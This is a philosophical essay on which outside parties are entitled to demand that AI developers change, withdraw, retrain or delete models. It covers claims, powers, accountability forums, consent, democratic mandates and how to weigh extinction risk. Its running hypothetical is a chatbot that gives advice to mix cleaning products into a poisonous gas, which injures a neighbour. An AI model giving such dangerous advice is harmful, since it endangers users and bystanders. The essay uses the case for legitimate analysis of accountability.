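# The standing and legitimacy of outside parties to demand changes, shutdowns or retraining from AI developers

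## What it means to be entitled to make a demand

Outside parties such as regulators, courts, customers, auditors, users and campaigners regularly tell AI developers to change a model, take it off the market or retrain it. A developer is the firm that trains a model and decides how to release it (European Union law says "provider"). Standing is the entitlement to make a particular demand of a particular party. It is broader than legal standing, which is only the right to bring a case in court. Standing may come from a relationship with the developer, such as being its customer or having been harmed by its product, or from a power granted by law or contract. Some people would add expertise and public support, though neither is an obvious source of entitlement. Legitimacy is a separate matter and concerns whether a party exercises its authority rightfully.

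Suppose a chatbot tells a paying user to clear a blocked drain with two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The user does so and suffers only a cough, but the gas drifts into the flat next door and puts a neighbour, who has never used the chatbot, in hospital. An auditing firm that the developer hired to test the model against a published safety standard finds that the model repeats the advice in one conversation out of fifty. The country's consumer ministry has statutory power to order dangerous products off the market. A citizen of another country, where the chatbot is not on sale, reads about the accident in the news. All five send the developer the same demand: "Take this model offline until you have fixed it."

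The sentence can be a request, a criticism, a demand or an order. A request leaves the developer free to say no. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* defends the view that a request works only if the addressee places some value, at its own discretion, in the person asking, so a developer that cares nothing for the foreign citizen's wishes can disregard this one. A criticism is a claim that the developer's conduct fell short of some standard. It can be correct whoever makes it, and it need not call for any action. A demand asserts that the developer already has a duty to comply, so that refusing would wrong someone. Some philosophers think a demand also presupposes a relation in which the two sides are accountable to each other. An order is meant to create a new duty, but if the foreign citizen has no authority over the developer, it creates none, however it is worded.

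A demand therefore needs a duty already in place, while an order needs the ability to make one.

### Claims and powers

Lawyers usually mark that difference by distinguishing a claim from a power. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that the word "right" covered several relations that had little in common. One of them is the claim. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and the right and the duty are two descriptions of one relation. A person holds a power when they can choose to change somebody's legal position. For example, someone who receives an offer to sell a house has the power to bind the seller by posting a letter of acceptance.

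A party subject to someone else's power is under what Hohfeld called a liability, which means only that the other party can change its legal position. His example is a Virginia statute that made certain men "liable to serve as jurors". Each man had no duty to serve until the litigants and court officers took the steps needed to call him. The developer is in the same situation before the ministry acts. Under the ministry's statute, it has no duty to withdraw the model until a valid order arrives, at which point the ministry also gains a claim to compliance.

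The scheme also works outside the law. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it, and A has a power if and only if A can alter A's own or another's claims, duties and so on. A promise gives the other person a claim, and a captain who tells a sailor to scrub the deck uses a power. For the five letter-writers, under the sort of law that most countries have, the position is roughly this:

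| Party | Claim against the developer | Power over what the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| User | To the service and care that the contract and consumer law promise | To cancel, to waive a complaint, to sue |
| Neighbour | To compensation, if the developer's carelessness caused the injury | To sue or to settle |
| Auditor | To the access and the fee in its contract | Whatever the contract confers, perhaps nothing |
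| Ministry | To compliance, once it has issued a valid order | To order withdrawal within its own territory |
| Citizen abroad | No legal claim; a moral one only if the danger reaches them | None |

Neither the user nor the neighbour can order the developer to take the model offline, but they can sue, and a court might order it. The auditor's entitlement depends entirely on how the contract is worded. If the contract says that the developer will suspend any model that fails the test, the developer must act on the auditor's finding of failure. Without that clause, the same finding is well-informed criticism that doesn't oblige the developer to suspend the model.

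Like everyone else, the citizen abroad has a right to demand safe products, in the sense of having no duty to keep quiet. Hohfeld called this absence of a duty a "privilege", and it does not give anyone else a duty to do as the citizen asks. He criticized an English judge for inferring from a person's liberty to act that other people had a duty not to interfere. In his example, the owners of a shrimp salad can permit someone to eat it without agreeing to let go of the dish. Likewise, the developer's liberty to run its model does not by itself give campaigners a duty to leave it alone. Whether they should have such a duty is, as Hohfeld said of the general case, a question of justice and policy.

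He also separated having a power from being free to use it. A landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z still has the power to make Z the owner, but wrongs Y by using it. Likewise, the ministry's power to issue a binding order does not settle whether it should issue this one.

### Who may ask for an account

Most of the five would want an explanation first, and a party may be entitled to one without being entitled to a withdrawal. The usual model of this narrower entitlement comes from a study of European public bodies, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the party to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. In the drain case, the developer would provide the conversation logs, describe the tests it ran before release, and explain why its filters missed the answer and why it had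 thought those precautions were enough. The forum would then question the developer, and could challenge both the completeness of the report and the conduct itself, before passing judgement. Finally, the developer might face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and it is this possibility that separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

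The duty to explain can be formal, as before a court, or informal, or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The forum itself does not need the power to punish. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce their suggestions, and the pressure comes from parliament. So the auditing firm could be a forum without the power to command anything, as long as someone with that power reads its report.

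Bovens distinguished accountability from control, because a direct order can steer conduct without anyone having to explain anything. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies his model to AI and makes "updates" to the system a separate step after the sanction. The separation matters because a developer can answer every question, pay the fine and leave the model unchanged. Kun regards the update as the real purpose of accountability.

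The model does not settle who may act as the forum. Bovens said there are at least five types: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. An interest group counts as a forum if the actor must answer to it, but the developer and the group will be arguing about whether the developer must. Bovens doubted that many panels of citizens and stakeholders qualified, since they often could neither judge nor sanction. For AI, Kun names managers, citizens, stakeholder groups and regulators as possible forums. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to the king, and the charter backed them with force. Those barons could cite a clause that named them, and of the five letter-writers, only the ministry and perhaps the auditor can do anything similar.

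Outside parties without established standing have to assert it and see how the other side responds. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which affected people, public-interest groups, workers or regulators directed specific demands at those responsible for an AI system. It describes these challengers as asserting "forum standing", and finds that the institutions they challenged often denied responsibility, restricted the challenge or avoided scrutiny. This is good evidence of how such disputes unfold, but it cannot show which challengers were entitled to an answer, because a company can ignore a challenger who has standing, and people can claim standing without having it.

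Bovens offered three criteria for judging an existing arrangement: whether it helps elected bodies control those who act for them, whether it restrains abuse of power, and whether it helps the organisation learn. He devised them for governments, and they can conflict. Judicial review, for example, restrains power well but serves elected majorities less well. If we extend the criteria to the drain case, the ministry scores well because it answers to a parliament, and so does the auditor, because the developer would learn most from the auditor. The neighbour scores poorly on all three, even though she is the one in hospital. Her entitlement to an answer seems to rest on what the developer did to her, regardless of the effects of letting her ask.

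### Lawful, accepted, legitimate

Suppose the ministry does issue its order. Someone who calls the order "legitimate" may mean that the statute permits it, that the public supports it, or that the ministry was right to exercise its authority in this way. Fallon (2020), writing about the US Supreme Court in *Author's Response*, calls these legal, sociological and moral legitimacy. The plainer names used here are lawfulness, acceptance and legitimacy, with "legitimacy" reserved for the moral sense. Usage varies a good deal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance, the belief among the governed that a power is rightful, and argues that an AI system can perform well without earning it.

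Each can occur without the other two:

- **Lawfulness alone.** A statute lets the ministry withdraw any product for any reason, and the courts uphold it. The minister uses it against the chatbot because of an unflattering answer about the minister's family. The public is disgusted. The order is still law.
- **Acceptance alone.** A group threatens to publish the home addresses of the developer's staff, with their children's schools, unless the model goes offline. This is a crime and a wrong, and most of the country cheers. Fallon's own example of acceptance without moral legitimacy is the Nazi regime, which may have had a good deal of it in Germany in the 1930s.
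- **Legitimacy alone.** A government that part-owns the developer has banned public complaints about it. The neighbour publishes hers anyway, asking for her hospital costs and a corrected model. Her neighbours think her a troublemaker. She breaks the law and persuades nobody, and she is entitled to what she asks.

Being entitled to make a demand is also different from being able to secure compliance. A lawful penalty is still lawful if the company doesn't pay it. Pi and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which did not comply with fines under the EU's data protection law and had no establishment in the EU or assets there to seize.

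A demand can be legitimate and still be mistaken. Fallon argues that a court's legitimate judgement deserves respect even from people who think it wrong. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes a similar view to John Rawls, for whom legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. The ministry could legitimately order the withdrawal of a model that later turns out to have been safe. The developer would have grounds to appeal, but also a duty to comply in the meantime. The citizen abroad may be right about what is wrong with the model and still have no standing to demand a fix. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether an institution gets this kind of authority from consent, elections, expertise or fair procedure.

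A developer might try to settle the matter by creating its own forum. Abiri discusses the Oversight Board, the court-like body Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. Abiri concludes that such procedures can make a company's use of power look less arbitrary without explaining why the company should hold that power at all.

### What the developer would have to do

The demand "Take it offline until you have fixed it" combines several kinds of work, and telling them apart requires knowing what a model is. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a file of billions of numbers or more that training adjusts little by little until the outputs are good enough. When a user types a question, a fairly ordinary program combines the text with those numbers in a long series of calculations and produces the answer piece by piece. The file has no line about a particular topic that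 an engineer could delete.

The lightest demand is for the developer to change safeguards or settings without changing the model's weights. For example, the developer could rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or add a filter that blocks answers about mixing chemicals. The developer can make such a change within hours and undo it just as fast. However, a crude filter may also block correct warnings never to mix those chemicals.

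Withdrawing a model ends outside access to it, in one country or everywhere, but the developer keeps it and its staff can still use it. Withdrawal therefore does not address fears about what the model may do inside the company. A shutdown ends all operation, including the developer's own use, though the weights can be stored and run again later.

Retraining ranges from a short extra round of training on examples of safe answers to a new run from the beginning, which can take months and a great deal of computing. It may be meant to change the model's behaviour or to remove the effect of certain data, though removing that effect is technically hard. Retraining produces new weights, possibly with new faults, and the old weights remain until someone destroys them. Model deletion means destroying a model's weights, including any backups. Parties usually demand it because of how the developer obtained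 the training data. A developer that still has its data and code can train a similar model afterwards, but must pay for the training again.

All of this assumes that the developer holds the only copies. Many developers publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. Each copy then runs on its holder's own machine without contacting the developer, and the holder can duplicate it at almost no cost. The developer cannot shut those copies down. A car maker that recalls a model knows how many cars it built, and a car in the workshop is off the road, but nobody has a list of the copies of a published model, and a person who deletes one may have others. The developer can only stop distributing the file, ask hosting sites to remove it and warn the people who use it, which is a reason to raise objections before release. Stolen weights pose the same problem.

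These demands are hard to rank by severity. A month's shutdown may hurt the developer less than full retraining would, but hurt its customers far more. Still, some demands are clearly more severe than others, and these need stronger justification for two main reasons. First, they harm people who did nothing wrong. The neighbour's claim is against the developer, but a worldwide withdrawal also takes the service from every user who relies on it, including people abroad over whom her country's ministry has no authority. Second, mistakes become harder to repair. If the ministry blocks the chatbot for two weeks and the auditor's figure proves wrong, the developer can switch it back on, but after a deletion that may be impossible.

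So a party should have to show why a milder measure would not be enough. If a filter reliably stops the dangerous answer, the accident supports demands for a filter and compensation, but it does not seem to support deletion. If the filter fails and people keep getting hurt, the case for withdrawal quickly becomes stronger. When the danger is severe, it is also reasonable to act on less proof. A temporary withdrawal based on incomplete evidence is easier to defend than a permanent measure based on the same evidence, because delay can lead to deaths and the developer can restore access later.

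One can object that some claims do not depend on weighing the burdens on each side. Hohfeld's trespasser must leave X's land even if staying harms nobody and leaving is a great nuisance. A person whose private records were used as training data without permission might similarly argue that the developer has no right to keep what it made from them, however useful it is. If that argument succeeds, it can support deletion even if there has been no accident. But the person would have to show that their claim extends to the whole model, including everything that came from other people's data, which is much more than the neighbour needs to prove about the drain.

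## Claims that come from a relationship with the developer

If the neighbour in hospital and the citizen abroad sent the developer identical letters about the drain, most people would think the developer owed the neighbour a reply but would hesitate to say the same about the citizen, even though both letters were equally right. A demand seems to need something besides being right, and the philosopher Stephen Darwall has built a theory of morality around this further requirement.

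Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, supposes that someone is standing on your foot. You could get them to move by making them see that you are in pain and that pain is bad, perhaps just by grimacing. That gives them a reason to end the pain, but a passer-by strong enough to pull them away has the same reason. You could instead demand that they move. You would then be telling them that they may not do this to you, and that you will have grounds for complaint if they carry on. They can accept the demand as a reason only if they accept your authority to make it.

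Darwall calls a reason second-personal if it exists only because someone has the authority to make a demand of someone else, who is then accountable for complying. In *Moral Obligation*, Schaab (2022) illustrates the idea with Darwall's example of a sergeant, whose order to fall in gives a platoon a new reason to do so.

On this account, facts about which outcome would be best can never show on their own that anybody may demand it. If a campaigner proved that taking the chatbot offline would save lives, the developer would have an excellent reason to do so, just as the passer-by has a reason to help with your foot. But the campaigner would still have to say who owes what to whom. Being an expert does not entitle someone to make the demand either. In *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, Stern (2014) recounts Darwall's argument against the legal philosopher Joseph Raz that a master of Chinese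 cooking cannot insist that you follow his instructions, however wise it would be to do so.

Darwall also describes a person who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet but denies being answerable to anyone for it. A developer can take the same attitude to safety, testing every model and withdrawing those that fail while insisting that its rules are its own business. Its conduct may be faultless, but it does not accept that the neighbour has a right to that conduct, so it would not think she had grounds for complaint if it later dropped the rules.

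### Owing something to a particular person

A developer that breaks a promise to a customer does something wrong, and it also wrongs the customer. Philosophers call a duty owed to a particular person a directed duty, and it is the counterpart of a claim in Hohfeld's sense. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, points out that only the person owed the duty can insist that the other party perform it, release them from it, claim an apology, or forgive them. The law has a similar division. The injured person generally decides whether to sue for damages, and a stranger cannot sue for her, but public officials decide whether to prosecute a crime, whatever the victim would prefer.

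Even an apology has to be addressed to the person who was wronged. Darwall remarks that a victim who finds sincere regret in the wrongdoer's diary has not found an apology. If the developer's engineers write a candid report on the drain accident and file it internally, the developer still owes the neighbour an apology.

On the account in Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* (2017), the developer owes this to her and not to her brother, who is just as upset, because of the roles they occupy. A promise involves someone who makes it, someone who receives it, and everyone else. The person who receives it typically has an interest in being able to count on it. That interest grounds a stronger complaint than anyone else has, so the duty is owed to that person. With the drain, the relevant role is being within reach of the fumes. People in that role have an interest in breathing safely that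 outweighs the developer's interest in skipping a test. Her brother lives in another town, so he isn't one of them.

### Which relationship supports which demand

The simplest claims come from a promise or contract. The person the developer made the promise to can demand that the developer keep it or pay compensation. Paying users are usually promised a working service, so their contracts more often support a demand to keep a model running than a demand to withdraw it. A contract supports a demand for withdrawal only if the developer agreed to withdraw the model, for instance in a suspension clause like the one the auditor might have. A pledge on the developer's website is a harder case. Darwall holds that a promise requires two parties who recognise each other's authority, and it is unclear who the second party to a public pledge is.

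People may still have come to rely on the pledge or the product. A clinic that has run its appointments through the model for two years cannot require the developer to supply it forever just because the clinic depends on it. But if the developer encouraged that dependence, it seems to owe the clinic honest information about known faults and enough notice to move elsewhere. The clinic can demand both, as well as repair of any fault that makes the model unsafe for its advertised purpose.

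Customers like the clinic also have leverage, which is easy to confuse with a claim. In *Kant and the Second Person*, Schaab explains Darwall's contrast between holding someone accountable and "goading" them, which means threatening to do something they dislike unless they comply. If the clinic threatens to move to a competitor, it is goading the developer, and the threat may well work even if the developer owes the clinic nothing.

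The neighbour's injury gives her a claim to an explanation and an apology, and to compensation for any harm the developer's carelessness caused. It does not obviously give her a claim to have the model changed. The developer would still owe her all of these things if it had destroyed the model an hour after the accident. If the gas had drifted the other way and missed her, she could still object to living beside the same danger. Her demand to end the danger rests on her continuing exposure to it, and the injury is evidence of how serious it is.

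Few of the people whose writing, photographs or records went into the training data chose their relationship with the developer. If they gave permission on certain terms, the developer must honor those terms. If it took private records without asking, they can demand that it stop using the records, and perhaps that it pay. Claims over published text are more contested, because authors expect strangers to read and learn from it. Each person's share of the training data is tiny, so people usually object to the taking itself rather than to a measurable loss.

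Removing that share could mean retraining the whole model. The difficulty is a weak excuse for the developer, which did the mixing, but other people now depend on the model. Under Roman law, someone whose stolen timber had been built into another person's house could not have the house pulled apart, but could sue for twice the timber's value. A similar rule seems right for a single page of text in a model that hospitals use, but less so if the model can reproduce a patient's medical file, because the developer is then still exposing the patient.

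A developer can put people at risk without ever having dealt with them. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives the example of strangers on a pavement. You owe it to them not to block their way, although you have never met them or promised them anything. Jonker likewise thinks we owe each person we have not yet encountered reasonable measures to limit the harm our activities do to their health. So the developer owes precautions to everyone its model might endanger, and they can demand them. If no precaution is good enough, they can demand that the developer stop.

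### Taking the model away from everyone

The neighbour's claim concerns her own safety, while withdrawal would affect millions of people. A customer who feared bad advice would have trouble justifying so broad a measure, because the developer could close the account and refund the money without affecting other users. It cannot protect the neighbour this way, because it does not know which of its users live next door to her. Any measure that keeps her safe has to cover every user whose mistakes could reach her. A bystander's claim can therefore support a much wider measure than a customer's, even though only the customer has a contract.

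Her claim still has limits. It supports withdrawal only if no filter would keep her safe, and even then it does not support withdrawal on another continent. She also cannot give up other people's claims. If she accepts a payment and drops her complaint, the developer still owes precautions to the other people on her street.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, concludes that AI companies need collective, democratic consent, because the medical model of informed consent from each person does not suit projects on this scale. He argues that if everyone on earth had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and the technical progress behind much of the world's wealth would stop. If some people could not refuse, it would be odd to speak of their consent. Without a veto, an individual can claim protection only from risks that others cannot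 justify to her, not from all risk. Someone therefore has to compare her risk with what other people stand to gain or lose.

### One in a million, eight billion times

Häggström calculates that a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive would cause 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat this figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses leads to absurdities. On some estimates of how many people could live in the future, even a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup> gives trillions of expected deaths, a standard that would rule out even crossing a road. Each living person can complain only of a one-in-a-million risk, roughly what drivers accept on a day's journey.

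The same expected number of deaths can come about in two ways. If the risks are independent, as when a model occasionally gives somebody fatal advice, about 8,000 people will die, with a 95% chance that the number is between roughly 7,800 and 8,200. If everyone shares a single risk, as in Häggström's case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does.

Philosophers who aggregate complaints count both cases as 8,000 deaths and weigh them against the total benefit. If the model would prevent 20,000 deaths by improving medical care, the sum favours release. If it would mainly save people time, it would have to save an enormous amount of it. Aggregation gives the developer a weighty reason, but no single person suffers 8,000 deaths, so it is hard to say whose complaint the total is. The total looks more like the badness of the pain in your foot, which anyone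 can point out.

Other philosophers refuse to add up harms to different people, because of cases like one in Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). A man lies unconscious on a railway line, and stopping the train will make its passengers late. It seems wrong to run him over however many passengers there are, yet if we summed their delays, enough passengers would outweigh his life. So these philosophers compare one person's complaint with another's, and generally try to minimize the strongest complaint. They disagree about when to measure it. On the *ex ante* view, each person's complaint is their own chance of dying, measured before the event. On the *ex post* view, the complaint belongs to whoever ends up dying, and is weaker the less likely it was that anyone would die.

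The risk is easy to justify *ex ante*. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of death has a weaker complaint than a user who would lose their livelihood without the model, even though 8 billion people face the same chance. The risk is much harder to justify *ex post* if the chances are independent, because someone is then practically certain to die. That person's complaint is almost as strong as a complaint against certain death, and no other person's convenience can match it. But the same reasoning might also forbid much of ordinary life. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, criticizes both views and proposes counting the harms that occur as well as the risks people have to live under.

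The *ex post* view gives a stranger result when everyone shares the risk. Each of the 8 billion people could complain of being killed, but each complaint is discounted to a millionth of its weight because the catastrophe is so unlikely, and the view doesn't allow complaints to be added together. Someone who reasons this way would condemn the fatal advice but might permit the gamble with extinction, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

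Curran accepts a conclusion of this sort. In her example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk that AI kills all 100 million people in a country. Halving the risk saves 50 lives in expectation, but she argues that sceptics of aggregation must treat the patients. Unlike her philanthropist, though, a developer creates the risk it imposes, and that is usually harder to excuse than failing to reduce a risk someone else created.

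On a middle position, complaints may be added together if they are serious enough compared with the complaint on the other side. Under Curran's test, they are serious enough if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare someone else the larger one. A man who sees a child choking across a road must go and help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him, so tiny risks do not add up against ten near-certain deaths. But this result depends heavily on the dying patients in her example. People may surely refuse a one-in-a-million chance of death if it would only spare a stranger some tedious typing. Against benefits of that kind, the 8 billion complaints can be added, and the release is probably wrong on the middle position.

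The average risk can also be low when a few people are in great danger. Suppose everyone will ask the model about a common medicine, and the dose it recommends kills people who have a rare, undiagnosed condition. If 8,000 people have it, everyone can reasonably put their own risk at one in a million, but those 8,000 are almost certain to die. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by the objective risk of harm, not by our ignorance of who will be harmed. On that approach, the 8,000 have complaints of nearly full strength before anyone, including them, knows who they are.

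Repetition makes small risks harder to defend. Dougherty (2013) observes in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that it seems acceptable to expose a person to a tiny risk of death to cure their headache, but that anyone who keeps doing this will probably kill someone. Häggström applies similar reasoning to AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If each new model carried that risk on its own, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

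Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything. Others put it far lower. If the risk is 10%, each person has a grave complaint of their own, so the dispute over whether complaints can be added together matters only if the risk is small, and nobody has established that it is. People exposed to a danger of unknown size have a good case for demanding that the developer measure it, and that it pause in the meantime if the risk could plausibly be high.

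### If anyone may demand

Darwall's theory also supports an objection to looking for a relationship that gives someone standing. You can tell the person to get off your foot because it is your foot. You can also say it as a representative of the moral community, whose members hold one another to the rule against stepping on feet, and any bystander can do the same. On this view, the citizen abroad can demand that the developer stop endangering people even though she is not a customer.

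Darwall does not think this makes the victim's position redundant, because a representative has no discretion. The citizen can call on the developer to stop doing wrong, but she cannot release it from its duty, claim compensation or forgive it. If the developer offers either to move the neighbour to another flat at its expense or to fit her home with gas detectors, the neighbour may pick whichever she likes. The citizen has no say in that choice, but she can still object that the rest of the street is in danger.

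Wallace doubts that an outsider's authority matters even to the demand to stop. *Bipolar Obligation* quotes his example of becoming indignant at Robert Mugabe's treatment of dissidents in Zimbabwe. Mugabe had good reason to treat them humanely, but that reason did not come from Wallace's authority to hold him to it. If anyone's authority mattered, it was the dissidents'. Darwall replies that Mugabe could not properly accept their complaint without blaming himself, and that blaming himself means looking at his conduct from a standpoint anyone could share. The dissidents' special authority therefore presupposes a general one. A drawback of this reply is that the victims' claim seems to depend partly on everyone else's.

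A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether "the moral community" can demand anything. If three strangers are each out in a snowstorm, it is true that "we are in a snowstorm", but they do not form a group that could speak. Two people playing patty-cake do form a group, because they can play only if each takes the game to be something they are doing together. Eight billion people exposed to the same model look more like the strangers. They may all have complaints, and some may voice them, without having made a demand as a group.

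Wallace and the philosopher Ariel Zylberman object that demands cannot create duties, because enslaving people was wrong whether or not anyone demanded their freedom. Schaab replies that Darwall bases duties on what people could legitimately demand, whether or not they actually demand it. If that is right, the developer cannot excuse the drain advice by pointing out that nobody had complained about it. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* is more critical, arguing that Darwall faces a dilemma because he holds both that a demand gives its hearer a reason they would otherwise lack and that all moral obligation works this way.

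Wallace's alternative doesn't rely on the community. According to *The Moral Nexus* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats all of interpersonal morality as directed duties, which are owed to particular people, as promises are. An outsider then has a claim only if the developer's conduct might affect her. This explains why the citizen abroad seems to be meddling in the drain case. The view works less well when there is no particular victim. For example, Darwall mentions a possible duty not to foul the environment, which might hold even if we owe it to no one.

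The choice between Darwall's view and Wallace's matters less the further the danger spreads. If a model threatens only people in one country, Darwall's view allows a foreigner to demand that the developer stop, but Wallace's does not. If the model threatens everyone, the foreigner has her own claim under both views.

### Hypocrites and accomplices

Suppose a rival company angrily complains to the developer about the drain advice, while its own chatbot gives the same answer. Many philosophers would say the rival has lost its standing to blame the developer. A popular explanation is that blame appeals to a rule that binds everyone equally, and the rival, by exempting itself, rejects the equality that gave it standing. It can usually recover that standing by admitting the fault and fixing its own product.

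The problem is different for an accomplice, such as an investor who pressed the developer to skip its chemical safety tests and now denounces the result. The investor is asking the developer to answer for a decision they shared. The developer can fairly reply that both of them should answer to the neighbour.

Neither reply permits the developer to carry on. It may not owe the rival an explanation, but it still has to fix the model, because its duty is to the people breathing the fumes and the rival's conduct doesn't make the fumes less harmful. If Darwall is right that blaming someone means joining a demand that every other member of the community can make, the others can still make that demand when the rival is disqualified.

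Victims keep their own claims too, even if they have behaved badly. A man who constantly treads on other people's feet may sound ridiculous when he complains that you are standing on his, but you must still get off. If people who ignore others' rights could not insist on their own, a developer could freely expose them to poison, which is hard to believe.

Sometimes misconduct does defeat the demand itself, because the duty depended on the other party's conduct. Suppose two developers agree to suspend any model that fails a certain test, and one keeps selling a failing model. That developer can hardly insist that the other honour the agreement. The other may still owe a suspension to the people its model endangers, but it no longer owes one to its competitor. Similarly, a user who clicks past three clear warnings to get the drain recipe weakens his own complaint about the cough, but not the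 neighbour's.

A campaigner who uses the chatbot every day while demanding its shutdown is a less clear case. She is a hypocrite if she says that using it is wrong, but not if she says only that the developer should not run it without better safeguards. That demand doesn't exempt her from anything, just as a bus passenger who demands better brakes isn't claiming an exemption. People who helped build the model may have a particular duty to press for a change because they share responsibility for the danger, though they should expect others to bring up their part in it.

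The developer may also suspect that its rival is exaggerating for commercial reasons. This concerns the rival's credibility, which is separate from its standing. The developer can resolve much of the doubt by asking its own chatbot the question about the drain a few hundred times.

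## What could make an order binding: consent, democracy, expertise and fair procedure

The neighbour's claim rests on a duty that the developer has whether or not she writes to it. But if the consumer ministry orders the chatbot off the market, it expects the developer to comply even if the developer has fixed the filters and correctly believes the model is now safe. Such an order is meant to give the developer what Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call a "content-independent" reason to comply. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has this kind of reason to follow even the silly ones.

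Punishment alone cannot make an order binding. If the fine were the developer's only reason to comply, the ministry would be in the same position as a highwayman demanding a wallet, a comparison that Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, applies to states in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes being justified in using force from having the power to impose duties. To seize a server, officials need only be justified in using force, but if they order the developer to switch it off, they are claiming the power to impose a duty and need some ground for that claim.

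### Consent

An order is easiest to justify if the developer agreed in advance to obey it. Such consent goes further than an ordinary promise because the developer lets someone else create new duties for it later.

The difference matters for voluntary codes. Suppose a code commits its signatories to test every model for dangerous chemical advice and publish the results, and a standards office monitors them. A developer that signs has promised the tests and the publication. It has not agreed to take a model offline when the office tells it to, unless the code also contains a suspension clause like the one the auditor might have. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission's powers come from legislation and apply to companies that never signed.)

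A signature covers only the version of the code that the developer signed, unless the code provides for amendments. The developer also cannot sign away what it owes to other people. If the code allows poisonous advice in one conversation out of fifty, the neighbour can still object.

Signing may also be less free than it looks. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak state can hardly be said to join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, since staying out would harm it so much. A small developer may feel the same pressure to sign a code if hospitals buy only from signatories. Yet people often make binding commitments to escape something terrible, as when they buy health insurance or surrender in a war. Whether such a commitment binds seems to depend on whether the other side was entitled to impose the alternative. A hospital is entitled to refuse to buy an untested model, but an official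 is not entitled to threaten an unrelated tax investigation to get a signature.

Perhaps a developer consents to a country's rules simply by selling there. Philosophers call this tacit consent, and A. John Simmons sets conditions for it. Everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, how and when to consent must be clear, and refusing must be neither difficult nor ruinous. David Hume thought that staying in one's native country failed as consent, because most people can't realistically leave. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. The theory fits companies better, because a developer that opens an office, translates its product and charges customers in a new country has chosen to be there, usually on legal advice, and can leave.

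Even so, the ministry's authority cannot come only from a company's decision to sell in the country. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom and proposes a meeting. The directors' silence does not count as agreement, though it would have if the chairman had made the same proposal. If a campaign group announced that any company selling in the country thereby accepted the group's orders, those companies would not be bound. The ministry can treat market entry as acceptance only if it already has some right to set terms for the market.

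Requiring consent also gives the wrong result when a developer refuses. The most careless company has the most to gain by not signing, and it would be odd if the neighbour's protection depended on its signature. Some philosophers therefore hold that certain ends, such as physical safety or a working system of justice, are urgent enough to justify authority without consent. Simmons replies that a good cause does not entitle an organisation to give orders. Protecting human rights does not give Amnesty International the right to charge you dues, and presumably protecting lives does not give an AI safety charity the right to order a shutdown. The usual answer is that a state settles one set of rules for everybody, which a charity cannot do, but this leaves open who gets to settle them.

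### A mandate from voters

The ministry can answer that voters elected the legislature, the legislature gave the ministry its powers in a product safety act, and the minister appointed the official who signed the order. This is what Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, call indirect authorisation, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. They distinguish it from direct authorisation, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament.

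The best argument that the act binds even a developer that thinks it foolish rests on equality. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable but still need one rule, and elections, at least ideally, let them choose it while treating every citizen as an equal. If a developer could set the act aside because its engineers disagreed with it, the engineers' opinion would count for more than everyone else's.

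Voters' influence over officials weakens as the chain between them gets longer. Legislators who ban "unsafe products" have decided very little about chatbots, and an official has to decide whether one bad answer in fifty is unsafe. Buchanan and Keohane argue that somewhere along such a chain the public's influence becomes "merely nominal", and that this problem is worse for international bodies than for national ones because they add links. Old statutes raise a similar difficulty. The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 was issued under export-control law, which is much older than today's chatbots.

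A legislature can strengthen the chain by specifying what the agency may order and for how long, by questioning the minister afterwards, and by amending the act if it dislikes the result. The chain is probably weak if no elected official could undo the order. Governments can also extend the chain to private bodies, as they did in the Geneva Conventions, which gave the International Committee of the Red Cross the task of monitoring humanitarian law. An AI standards body could get its authority the same way, but governments would have to grant it, however good the standards were.

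A democratic mandate also covers only the people who gave it. Democratic governments answer to their own publics and tend to neglect foreigners, so a national vote does little to justify an order that shuts down a model worldwide. A foreign developer can also object that the order binds it even though its staff had no vote. This objection seems weaker if the order covers only sales in the country, because the developer chose to enter that market.

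### Expertise

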